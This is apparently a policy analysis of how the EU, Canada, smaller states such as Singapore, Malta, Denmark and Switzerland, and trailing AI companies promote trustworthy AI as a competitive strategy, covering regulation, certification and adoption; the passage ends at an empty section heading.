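Europe's commitment to privacy is much older than its worry about falling behind in AI. The EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995, and the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012. When national leaders asked for a European approach to AI in October 2017, they also asked for high standards of data protection, digital rights and ethics. The lag therefore can't have created the preference for trust, though it may have made that preference more useful.

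Governments didn't apply their principles consistently. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) reports that a coalition of member states led by France pushed for exceptions, including one for national-security uses of AI. She argues that this effectively lets governments use AI for mass surveillance in public places. That exception has a legal basis, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its members, but a commitment to rights doesn't explain why governments wanted looser rules for themselves than for companies.

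The single market gave the EU another reason to act. If France, Germany and Poland each passed a different AI law, a company would have to satisfy all of them to sell across Europe. The European Commission warned in 2020 that national initiatives could split the market and weaken citizens' trust. It's hard to know how much this mattered to officials, because they would have had to stress the market even if they cared mostly about rights. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and the AI Act relies mainly on its power to harmonise the single market.

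The EU may also have relied on regulation because it lacked industrial power. It had few large AI companies, but it could set conditions for anyone who wanted to sell to Europeans. Csernatoni describes the EU's regulatory stance as partly "a geopolitical strategy". The Commission's ambitions were global. Officials wrote in 2018 that the EU's existing rules "can set the global standard", and a year later that they "will".

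The EU's lag in AI could also matter apart from the motive claim, because strict rules are politically easier for a government when foreign companies bear much of the cost. This holds whether or not any customer will pay extra for trustworthy products. But the EU doesn't need to be behind in an industry to regulate it. It also strictly regulates chemicals and cars, and European companies are among the world's largest in both industries.

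The EU would probably have regulated AI without a capability gap. The gap is more likely to have influenced how officials promoted the rules, since calling regulation a competitive advantage helps defend it to worried companies. The strongest evidence that the gap motivated the rules would be an admission that Europe couldn't match American spending and had chosen trust instead. The Committee's press release comes closest, but an advisory body's press office wrote it eight years after the policy began.

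### When EU rules spread abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules can shape products far outside Europe without any treaty. Companies adapt to the rules to keep their European customers, then sell the same product everywhere. Some later ask their own governments for similar laws so that local competitors face the same costs.

Bradford gave five conditions for this. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and a preference for strict ones. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, which is truer of consumers than of capital, since a bank can move its money to escape a rule. Finally, companies must find it more practical to make one product for the whole world than to make a separate version for Europe.

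AI meets the last condition only in part. Training a leading model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a second one for Europe, so rules about training could affect users everywhere. Rules about use are easier to confine to Europe. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can keep detailed records and require human review for its European customers only. Companies can also withhold a product from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that handled images as well as text. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation.

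The Brussels effect also works against trust branding. A trust brand helps European companies only if it sets them apart from their rivals, but the Brussels effect makes those rivals adopt the same standards. If American developers follow EU rules in the AI they sell worldwide, the world may be safer, but "made under EU rules" will no longer distinguish European products.

European companies could still benefit from learning the rules first. In *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act*, a market analysis for a European industry association, Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025) argue that early experience with the Act gives European companies a "first-mover" advantage. That advantage is limited, because foreign companies that sell in Europe have to follow the Act from the same dates.

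### What the CE marking certifies

The AI Act could provide the trust mark the brand needs. Manufacturers already put the CE mark on toys, machines and medical devices to declare that these products meet EU safety rules. The Act extends this marking to AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, education, biometric identification and access to essential services.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Who does the checking depends on the system. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

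| Type of AI | Who checks it before sale under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants | The provider |
| Biometric systems | The provider if it fully follows official technical standards, otherwise an outside body |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever checks the product under its own safety law, often an outside body |
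| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | Nobody, though developers have separate duties |
| Systems that the Act doesn't class as high-risk | Nobody |

For most stand-alone systems, the marking is the provider's own statement, not certification by an outside body. It's still more than an empty claim because authorities can inspect the records, fine the provider and take the system off the market.

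A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a large company could save €1 million by ignoring those duties, a €15 million fine would deter it as long as the chance of getting caught was above 1 in 15. For small companies, the limit is whichever amount is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million therefore risks a fine of at most €150,000, and losing the right to sell might be the bigger threat. Both threats depend on inspectors, but in October 2025 the European Commission reported that a significant number of member states hadn't yet set up the responsible authorities.

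The marking covers some harm to people who aren't customers. A job applicant doesn't buy the screening software, but the Act still obliges the provider to consider the applicant's rights. That protection is an important advantage of the law, because a company with a voluntary brand has much less reason to protect people who don't buy from it.

The CE marking doesn't certify that a system is better than its rivals, or that its customers control it. It also doesn't cover the general-purpose models that raise most of the concern about misuse and catastrophe. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce those risks, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. All three of the 2025 models whose training compute Epoch AI estimated, including Alibaba's, are above that threshold. But customers comparing chatbots won't find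 a CE marking that shows which developer did this work well.

The CE marking also can't serve as a European brand, because American and Chinese providers that meet the requirements use it too. Like any minimum standard, the AI Act may even remove a trailing company's advantage in trust.

### How the EU loosened its rules

As Europe fell further behind in AI, the pressure to loosen its rules grew. In a 2024 report on Europe's economy, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed inconsistent and restrictive regulation for much of its weak competitiveness. Csernatoni cites the report's figures, which show that the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China, and that 73 per cent of foundational AI models since 2017 had come from the United States. At a summit in Paris in February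 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned Europe to relax its technology rules.

That year, the Commission dropped its proposal for an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. This hurt the trust strategy in particular, because accepting liability is a much more convincing signal than a statement of values. However, the EU updated its general product liability law in 2024 to cover software, and the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

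In November 2025, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a law that amends several others at once, with a separate part for AI. The Council, which represents national governments, gave that part its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication. The law firm Cooley says it came into force on 27 July. Its largest effect was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, including the conformity assessment.

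| Rule | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| The AI Office's full enforcement role | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Ban on using AI to create sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

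Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms new dates that delay the high-risk rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products. The omnibus came into force less than a week before the first of these rules would have applied, so companies have yet to sell a stand-alone system under the full set.

The omnibus also added some regulation. The law firm Garrigues lists the new bans among the omnibus's main changes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The EU delayed its rules for the systems that most often affect jobs, schooling and public services, but kept its timetable for supervising the most capable models.

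Sovereignty has become a larger part of what the EU promises. The Commission presented a technology sovereignty package in June 2026, the same month the Council approved the delays. Control over technology is harder for a leading American company to copy than safety testing, but it mostly benefits the buyer and does little to protect anyone else.

### Does a looser rulebook mean less safety?

A promise of trustworthiness is most convincing when the actor keeps it even to its own disadvantage. The EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI before they applied, amid concerns about competitiveness. A foreign buyer might reasonably conclude that the remaining rules could also change if they become expensive. Csernatoni argues that the retreat risks weakening the EU's credibility in setting standards for others.

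The retreat is also evidence of the EU's motive. If the EU cared only about fundamental rights, a wider capability gap would be no reason to delay protecting them. But if it chose trust to stay competitive, a growing gap would eventually give it a reason to work on capability instead, because trust can make up for only a moderate gap. The omnibus therefore supports the claim that competitiveness affects how strict the rules are more strongly than the early strategy papers support the claim that it inspired them.

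But the delay also had a practical reason. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that companies worried about the original date because they lacked technical standards and guidelines. A company that has to prove its system is "accurate" without an agreed way to measure accuracy may spend its money on lawyers. If the standards arrive before December 2027, the company could spend that money on tests that find real faults. Applying the rule once companies can follow it might then protect people better than applying it earlier.

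Simpler rules can also help a company find problems. To check whether hiring software treats ethnic groups equally, a developer may need data about applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law protects. Orrick reports that the omnibus gives developers a wider legal basis for processing data to detect bias. Loosening this privacy rule could make the software fairer.

These replies justify some simplification, but they don't show that the delay is harmless. The 2024 Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If that exemption moves with the new dates, systems that companies sell during the extra 16 months could remain exempt for years. The delay also gives companies time to prepare but doesn't require them to use it for testing.

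Looser rules may do little to close the gap. Csernatoni argues that shortages of capital, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure hold Europe back far more than regulation does. Postponing a conformity assessment doesn't change that dependence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have nearly 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider has 2 per cent. Csernatoni accepts, however, that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, deters founders and investors. Visibly loosening the rules might therefore attract some money, even if they were never the main obstacle.

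### A market that nobody has measured

The EU's strategy is based on the assumption that trustworthy AI sells. Byrne and colleagues looked for evidence of this in their December 2025 market analysis and concluded that independent data on the growth of trustworthy AI as a separate market "are not available". They described the idea that compliance brings a market advantage as an assumption with an uncertain outcome.

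The Big Data Value Association, an industry and research group, published the analysis. Its authors came mostly from research centres and universities, with others from companies such as Volkswagen, and its reviewers included an Intel employee. Many of them work on trustworthy AI and would benefit from proof that it is a growing business, which gave them little reason to be so cautious. They even recommend promoting the message that "trust offers competitive advantage", although their analysis treats this as unproven.

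Byrne and colleagues suggest that activity in trustworthy AI is growing about as fast as AI in general. They infer this from public funding and the Act's requirements, not from sales. Even if they're right, trustworthy AI isn't gaining on the rest of the market.

The nearest thing to a sales figure is Byrne and colleagues' estimate that companies worldwide spent about $2.1 billion in 2023 on tools that help them manage AI risks and follow the rules. They attribute Europe's notable share largely to companies preparing for the AI Act, so much of this spending may reflect fear of regulators rather than demand from customers. The omnibus provides a way to find out, because it moved the deadline to December 2027. If European companies cut this spending after the change, they were probably buying the tools to satisfy the law, but if they keep buying at the same rate, customer demand may be the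 reason.

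## How do Canada and smaller states use trust in their AI strategies?

The European Union can make foreign companies follow its rules because few of them want to lose 450 million customers. Canada has about 41 million people, and Singapore, Switzerland, Denmark and Malta have fewer than 10 million each, so on their own they have much less leverage. They have relied more on voluntary tools, such as testing software, seals and certificates. Canada's government also has a domestic reason to promote trust, since many Canadians are reluctant to use AI.

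### What Canada promised before it fell behind

Canada launched one of the first national AI strategies in 2017, with C$125 million for research. The money paid for three research institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, and for professorships to keep leading scientists in the country. New Space Economy describes Canadian policy in this period as relying heavily on research capacity and talent. Ethics was a smaller part of the plan, which also aimed to make Canada a leader in thinking about AI's social and legal effects.

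The Montreal Declaration followed in December 2018. The Université de Montréal organised it and consulted hundreds of citizens and experts on its ten principles, which include privacy and prudence. Any person or organisation can sign the declaration, and nobody checks whether signatories follow it, so a signature alone doesn't show that a signatory is trustworthy. The federal government now presents the declaration as an example of Canadian leadership, though the government didn't write it.

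Canada had good reason at the time to think of itself as a leader in AI, because Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton had done much of the work behind modern systems while based there. It already lacked an AI company on the scale of Google, but it wasn't promoting ethics to make up for weak technology. As with the EU, the timing counts against that motive.

The government went further in June 2022, when it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger bill. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, for the worst offences. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* linked trust to adoption before the current strategy did, explaining that officials wanted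 Canadians to be able to trust the technology they use and wanted to encourage responsible adoption.

AIDA left many details for later, including which systems would count as high-impact. Officials planned to choose standards and certifications after the bill passed, according to the RAI Institute's *Canada’s Clarification of the Proposed AI and Data Act*. Critics objected that the ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry would also police it. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament before an election. The accountants' association CPA Ontario notes that the new strategy doesn't mention a separate AI law.

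Canada has since chosen narrower laws and voluntary commitments. The table shows their status in July 2026, according to the discussion paper *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

| Measure | Status in July 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct for generative AI | Voluntary, since 2023 | Risk management, public information and labelling by developers and companies that use AI |
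| Bill C-16 | Passed | Sexual deepfakes that people make without consent |
| Bill C-25 | Passed | Election misinformation that people spread with AI |
| Bill C-34 | Before Parliament | Harmful content on social media, and chatbots that pose as humans or encourage self-harm |
| Bill C-36 | Before Parliament | Personal data, including its use in automated decisions |

These laws could protect people who never bought an AI product, such as the victims of deepfakes. None of them is a general law on how companies must test AI models before release. That leaves the voluntary code, which signatories can ignore without penalty. *Canadian Organizations Sign On to Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* (Werner, 2024), a news item that its publisher later updated, reports that the code had grown from 40 signatories to more than 55 by mid-2025.

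### Trust as a way to raise adoption

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched "AI for All" on 4 June 2026. The plan is worth C$2.3 billion, according to CFJC Today's *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close ‘adoption gap’* (2026). The full text, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, calls trust the strategy's "north star", on the grounds that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. The Government of Canada's press release the next day, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), likewise says that "Trust makes adoption possible".

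The government admits that Canadians don't trust AI much. It cites a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which Canada ranked 42nd on trust in AI systems and 44th on AI training and literacy. Thirty-four per cent of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36 per cent think it is harmful, and half consider it a threat to humanity.

Businesses have been slow to adopt AI too. Only 12 per cent used it to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the government wants 60 per cent by 2034. Among small and medium-sized businesses the figure was about 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in France, 26 per cent in Germany and 29 to 42 per cent in the Nordic countries.

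In this part of the strategy, trust means Canadians' confidence in AI rather than a quality of Canadian AI. A government can raise that confidence by making AI safer or by persuading people that it is already safe enough. Making AI safer protects people, while persuasion protects them only if their worries were exaggerated and can harm them if the worries were justified. The planned laws on privacy and chatbots are an attempt to make AI safer. Free courses could make people's use of AI safer or persuade them that it is safe enough, since someone who learns how often a chatbot invents facts may trust it less and use it better.

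Distrust may not be what holds businesses back. Officials call low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on wider use of AI, but they also cite Statistics Canada's finding that 78 per cent of businesses that don't use AI see no benefit in it for their goods or services. Certification won't persuade a bakery to buy AI it has no use for. Officials describe this as "a translation problem" and propose practical applications for particular industries, which would help the bakery whether or not its owner trusts AI.

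The two explanations could overlap. A manager who thinks chatbots make too many mistakes might tell a survey that AI has no benefit, when the real objection is reliability. The 78 per cent doesn't rule out distrust as a cause, but it suggests that usefulness is the bigger obstacle.

In the second quarter of 2026, 19.2 per cent of Canadian businesses reported using AI over the previous year, up from 12.2 per cent a year earlier and about three times the share in 2024, according to the July discussion paper. Almost all of that period came before the strategy, and Canada had passed no general AI law in the meantime. Businesses seem to have adopted AI because it became more useful and because software companies built it into products they already had.

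To get from 19.2 to 60 per cent in eight years, Canada needs an increase of about 5 percentage points a year, and the latest increase was 7. At that pace it would reach its target without more trust, so reaching it wouldn't show that the trust measures worked. Growth may slow, however, once the keenest businesses have adopted AI. A looser definition of "adopted" would bring the target much closer, because nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized businesses have already experimented with generative AI.

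The government's spending reflects the priority on adoption. The strategy includes C$500 million to help businesses adopt and commercialise AI, C$700 million to give smaller companies affordable computing power and another C$500 million to invest in promising AI companies. The C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute equals about 2 per cent of the C$2.3 billion. The commentary *Federal budget 2025* argues that AI funding in the previous year's budget was also mostly for adoption and that the government played down regulation.

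### Trust as a way to win partners and customers abroad

AI for All also uses trust as a brand, as companies do. The government wants to make trustworthiness "a defining feature of Canadian models" and export them to a global market that it believes is looking for "trusted alternatives". Officials contrast Canadian AI with the "closed, monopolized, or values‑agnostic systems" that dominate the market. They describe AI as a game of scale in which other countries risk depending on a few powerful states and companies.

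Canadian officials admit a disadvantage in scale and offer trust as part of the answer, which is the strongest support for the motive claim in the Canadian case. They admit gaps in adoption, computing power and turning research into companies, but they don't admit that Canada's models are less capable. They write that Canada has "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world", meaning Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. The capability rankings don't support that description, since Canada's developers trail the leaders by at least as much as Mistral does.

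Exports are a secondary aim for Canada. The government lists numerical targets for business adoption, jobs, economic growth and AI training, but none for sales of trustworthy AI abroad. It has done more to find partners, and in February 2026 it launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany to share infrastructure, research and standards for evaluating AI. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) expects the alliance to attract foreign investment and "open new markets for Canadian firms".

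"Trusted" often means "friendly" in these plans. A trusted partner is a democratic ally that is unlikely to cut Canada off, and a trusted supplier is one from such a country. Calling them trusted is mainly a promise about sovereign control.

Sovereign control is hard to export, because a German ministry that replaces an American model with a Canadian one still depends on a foreign company, though it may like that company better. The ministry gains control only if it can run the model on its own machines and keep using it after a dispute. According to the Canadian government, Cohere's main selling point is that it can handle sensitive data in the most secure settings. A foreign buyer can check the terms of such an arrangement in a contract, but it can't check a claim that Canadian AI reflects Canadian values that way.

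Canada's international promises are no more binding than its voluntary code. When Canada joined an AI safety declaration in 2026, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (2026) questioned what the declaration could achieve without a way to enforce it.

### What has happened to Canada's certification?

The planned Canada Trusted AI Certification could make Canada's promise of trust useful to buyers. The strategy describes it in one sentence, as a programme to help Canadians identify trustworthy AI products, and gives no date, budget, criteria or certifier. CFJC Today described the whole strategy as "light on timelines and details".

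Seven weeks later, officials wrote in the discussion paper that they were still developing the programme. The government ran a public consultation on AI transparency from 23 July to 23 September. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) lists its five topics: AI-generated content, interactions with AI, information about AI systems, serious incidents and AI agents. Certification isn't one of them, but answers about what buyers want to know could help officials write its criteria. The government promised to publish a report on the responses.

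The measures to increase AI use moved faster. In September the government launched a C$13 million programme of free AI courses for up to a million students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers (Friesen, 2026, *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*). The strategy had promised to train only about 3,000 teachers. In October the government announced that the C$500 million for adoption and commercialisation was available (Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, 2026, *Government of Canada expands support to adopt and commercialize artificial intelligence*).

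Canada's budget of 5 November added C$1 billion to bring AI into government departments and services (Pringle, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, 2026). It also proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, and money for digital regulation and AI governance (NetNewsLedger, *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology*, 2026).

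A delay isn't necessarily a bad sign. A government can hand out grants within months, but certification criteria need more care because a bad certificate could mislead buyers for years. The Standards Council of Canada already accredits organisations that certify companies against AI standards, and the strategy renews funding for the council's AI programme. The RAI Institute, which runs its own certification programme, worked with the council on an earlier pilot that also included the Alberta bank ATB and the software company Fairly AI. The institute later reported that the pilot had been a success (RAI Institute). Such a small pilot can show that an assessment is workable without showing that customers care about the result.

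The government's hardest decision is what to certify. The discussion paper gives an example from May 2026. A Toronto man asked a car dealership about selling his car back, and a chatbot called "Quinn" offered him C$27,162.79 by text message. A human employee then withdrew the offer and told him that the dealership would pay C$20,000 at most. The dealership honoured the original offer only after the man went to the media.

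A certificate for the underlying language model wouldn't have helped this customer, because the problem was how the dealership used the model. According to the discussion paper, two tools based on similar models can carry very different risks. The government could certify each finished product instead, but assessors would have to repeat the work whenever a developer made a major change. Certifying a company's procedures would be cheaper, but the customer would learn less about the chatbot he was using.

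Some qualities are much easier to certify than others. Between January 2024 and March 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals published 132 decisions in which someone cited a fictitious case, and in 96 of them the judges found or inferred that AI had invented it. An assessor could give a legal research tool 1,000 questions and count the invented cases. No similar test can show that a general-purpose model will never help a criminal. A single label for "trustworthy AI" might therefore reassure buyers about dangers that the assessor barely examined.

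The law firm BCF expects the certification to create a "two-tier system for AI products". That would help buyers if uncertified products were worse. But a small company with a safe product might not be able to afford the assessment, and buyers would then wrongly avoid the product.

The certification also can't replace AIDA, which would have applied to high-impact systems whether or not customers asked for safety.

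### Singapore's free testing tools

Smaller states have tried more concrete instruments than Canada, and these differ most in who does the checking.

| State | Instrument | What it assesses | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | AI Verify, testing software from 2022 | An AI system | The company itself or a tester it hires |
| Malta | State certification, extended to AI from 2019 | An AI system | An independent auditor approved by the regulator |
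| Denmark | The D-seal, from 2021 | A company | The organisation behind the seal |
| Switzerland | Apertus, an open model from 2025 | The model itself | Anyone with the necessary skills |

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019. It is a voluntary guide to help companies assign responsibility for AI internally, decide how much human oversight a system needs, manage their data and communicate with customers. For example, a company might let an AI system recommend products without supervision but require a person to approve a medical decision.

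AI Verify, which followed in 2022, lets companies test whether their systems match such promises. The software tests a system's fairness, robustness and explainability. A fairness test might compare how often a lending system rejects men and women who would have repaid. The company also answers questions about its procedures, provides evidence for its answers, and receives a report at the end.

Singapore sets no pass mark for AI Verify and doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe, so the report isn't a certificate. Because the company chooses which system to test and whether to show anyone the results, AI Verify is better at helping honest companies find faults than at exposing dishonest ones.

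The uptake figures mostly measure interest. In 2023 Singapore released the software for anyone to use and set up a foundation to develop it, which started with more than 60 members. Membership doesn't show that a company has tested a product. A 2025 pilot is better evidence because it tested real applications, pairing 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. But 17 is a very small number.

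The AI Verify Foundation's leading members included Google, IBM and Microsoft. Singapore is therefore using AI Verify to sell itself as a good place to develop, test and use everyone's AI, rather than to set its own AI apart from American products. It has sold itself as a reliable place for banks in much the same way. Having the leading AI companies as members helps Singapore make this case.

Singapore's AI Verify is not mainly a remedy for public reluctance to use AI. The Canadian government reports that a larger share of people use AI in Singapore than in Canada.

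### Malta's certificate and Denmark's seal

Malta tried to make certification its main attraction for AI companies, having already built industries around licences for online gambling and financial services. In 2018 it created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, at first mainly to certify blockchain systems, which keep shared records across many computers. Its 2019 strategy then extended certification to AI, promising the world's first national programme of this kind.

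Malta's scheme required more of companies than Singapore's. An independent auditor had to examine the system, and the company had to keep records that investigators could use if something went wrong, so the certificate could have been an informative signal.

But the wider certification scheme attracted few applicants in its early years. A certificate helps a company only if its customers recognise the certifier, and customers in Germany or the United States had little reason to know Malta's. The home market of about half a million people was too small to make up for this. The AI Act has since removed much of the scheme's remaining purpose. A Maltese company with a high-risk system will need the CE marking, which is valid across the EU, so a national certificate would add expense with little benefit.

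Denmark made the commercial argument for trust explicitly. In 2018, a government expert group on data ethics proposed a seal as part of a plan to make responsible use of data a competitive advantage for Danish companies. The D-seal followed in 2021, created by business associations and the Danish Consumer Council with money from a private foundation, so neither the government nor the companies alone controlled it.

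The D-seal covered IT security and responsible data use, with AI as one part. It assessed companies rather than individual products, and the requirements depended on the company's size and the risks of its business. This made the seal practical for a small online shop, but it also meant that customers learned little from it about any particular AI system.

Seals like this one are hard to start because companies won't pay for a seal until customers recognise it, which happens only after many companies display it. A foundation can fund the first few years, but after that the seal needs enough paying companies or a large buyer, such as the government, that insists on it. Canada could avoid this problem by requiring its certificate in public contracts, since it already plans to use the government as an "anchor customer" for domestic AI.

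In 2025, 42 per cent of Danish businesses used AI, which is at the top of the Nordic range that Canada's government cites, so slow adoption doesn't explain why Denmark chose trust. But Denmark has no leading AI developer, so its companies compete mostly on how they use AI rather than on the models.

### Switzerland's open model

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, took a more unusual approach to earning trust with Apertus, a language model they built with the national supercomputing centre and released in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and details of the training data, so outsiders can study how they made the model. They also removed from the training data any material from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect it, even when the material dated from before the request.

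Buyers normally can't tell what a developer used to train its model. According to the Canadian discussion paper, developers rarely disclose training data in detail and have no widely adopted standard for doing so. With Apertus, a hospital can hire a specialist to check the training data for copyrighted or personal material instead of taking the developer's word.

A leader such as OpenAI or Anthropic would find this hard to copy, because publishing its training data would help competitors and could lead to lawsuits.

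Apertus lags in capability. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb for estimating training computation is to multiply these two figures together and then by six, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, a model that was already a year old at the end of 2026. Apertus is also below the AI Act's threshold for the most capable models.

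Openness isn't enough to establish that the model is trustworthy. Anyone can remove its safeguards, and publishing the training data doesn't show how it behaves. Its modest capability limits the harm it could do, but that comes from being behind, not from any safety work.

Switzerland did this without a general AI law. In February 2025 its government decided to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to adapt existing laws for particular sectors. The developers also designed Apertus to meet the EU's transparency requirements, which makes sense for a small country whose largest market is the neighbouring EU.

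### Trailing states that sell something else

The United Arab Emirates also trails the United States and China in AI, but it competes mainly through money, energy and computing power. In May 2025 it agreed with the American government to build a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, ten times the 500 megawatts in Canada's latest budget. The UAE also finances AI abroad, and Canada's strategy lists it as a source of investment in Canadian data centres.

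The Emirates did have to win the trust of a supplier, the United States. American officials worried that G42, the Emirates' main AI company, might pass technology to China. G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Cutting these ties was an informative signal because a company that planned to keep working with China would have lost more by doing so. It reassured the American government about security, but had little to do with whether G42's AI is fair or safe for the public.

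China's developers have competed mostly on openness and price. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it published the weights and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. A business could see the price before buying and test the quality within days, so DeepSeek did not much need a reputation for trustworthiness.

China's government regulates AI strictly in some respects. For example, it requires companies to label AI-generated content, while Canada had no such requirement for developers in July 2026. How strictly a state regulates AI therefore doesn't determine whether it makes trust its main selling point. Chinese officials promise safe AI in their diplomacy, but foreign customers choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and open.

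All these states are behind the United States in AI, but only some of them sell trust, so being behind can't by itself explain why they do. Four other explanations each fit some of the cases.

| Possible reason to sell trust | Cases that fit | Cases that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| The public distrusts AI | Canada | Singapore, where many people already use AI |
| The home market is small | Singapore, Malta, Denmark, Switzerland | The United Arab Emirates |
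| The country has respected regulators | Singapore, Denmark, Switzerland, Canada | Malta, which created a new regulator for the purpose |
| The country lacks the energy, capital or laboratories to compete on capability | Malta, Denmark | Canada, which has plenty of energy and is now investing in computing power |

Public opinion best explains Canada's use of trust. It is also consistent with some states not selling trust, because the KPMG and Melbourne survey found that people in emerging economies, including China and the Emirates, generally trust AI more than people in advanced economies do. A government whose citizens already trust AI has less reason to reassure them. But public opinion explains why a government would promote trust at home much better than it explains what that government would sell abroad.

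The size of a state's market seems to affect which policy instrument it uses more than whether it competes on trust. The EU can impose a law on foreign companies. Singapore has to offer them something they want to use, and when Malta made a similar offer, few wanted it. The Emirates also has a small market, but it can attract foreign companies with cheap energy and capital.

Whether a state has something else to sell probably matters most for exports. A state can sell computing power if it has energy and money, and cheap models if it has laboratories close to the frontier. Malta and Denmark had neither, while Singapore has plenty of capital but little land or energy for data centres. This matches the economics of differentiation, in which a trailing seller should choose trust when catching up on capability would cost it much more. However, the comparison covers only seven countries and several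 explanations overlap, so it can't reliably separate them.

Canada could be a better test because its circumstances are changing. If it builds the computing capacity planned in its latest budget and then talks less about trust abroad, trust was probably a substitute for scale. If the government still introduces the certification, with criteria strict enough to exclude some Canadian companies, it will have shown that it is willing to make sacrifices to keep its promise.

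## Are trailing AI companies safer than the leaders?

Governments that promote trustworthy AI leave most AI development to companies, so companies' records are a more direct test of whether trailing developers that market themselves as trustworthy are safer. By most measures they aren't. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek all got failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, and Mistral, the only one of the three that markets itself on trust, had the lowest score. Transparency is a partial exception, because a few smaller companies that sell to businesses disclose much more than any leader.

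### What trailing companies sell as trust

Mistral in Paris, Cohere in Toronto and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg have all sold trust to businesses and governments, by which they mostly mean giving customers control. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so a bank can run them in its own data centre. Cohere installs its models on customers' machines, even ones with no internet connection. Cohere's models can also cite the documents behind an answer, which makes errors easier to find. Aleph Alpha also offered German authorities and manufacturers local hosting and traceable answers.

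xAI and DeepSeek also trail the leaders, but neither has built a brand around trust.

| Company | Main offer | Components of trustworthiness in the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | European models that customers can run themselves | Sovereign control, and privacy for business customers |
| Cohere | Private installation for businesses and governments | Privacy, sovereign control and some reliability |
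| Aleph Alpha | Local hosting and traceable answers | Privacy, sovereign control and some reliability |
| xAI | A powerful chatbot with fewer restrictions | None as a main selling point |
| DeepSeek | Low prices and open weights | Sovereign control, for customers who host the model |

A model's brand is a poor guide to how well a buyer's data is protected. A company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers controls its data as fully as one that runs Mistral's. Mistral's own data policy is not distinctive. All nine companies in the AI Safety Index train on ordinary users' data by default. Mistral exempts its enterprise chatbot and paying software developers, and OpenAI and Google make similar exceptions for business customers.

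None of these companies sells itself mainly on preventing misuse or catastrophe. Cohere's 2025 safety framework concentrates on harms likely in business use, such as biased answers or insecure code. Mistral builds defence applications around European sovereignty and, according to the Future of Life Institute, disclaims responsibility for how customers use them. These choices fit buyers' incentives, since buyers gain more from control than from preventing misuse that harms outsiders.

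Aleph Alpha's history also suggests that trust can't make up for a large enough capability gap. The company trained its own language models until 2024, when it switched to selling software that lets organisations run AI, including other developers' models. Its founder explained that a European language model was no longer enough to support a business.

### What the AI Safety Index found

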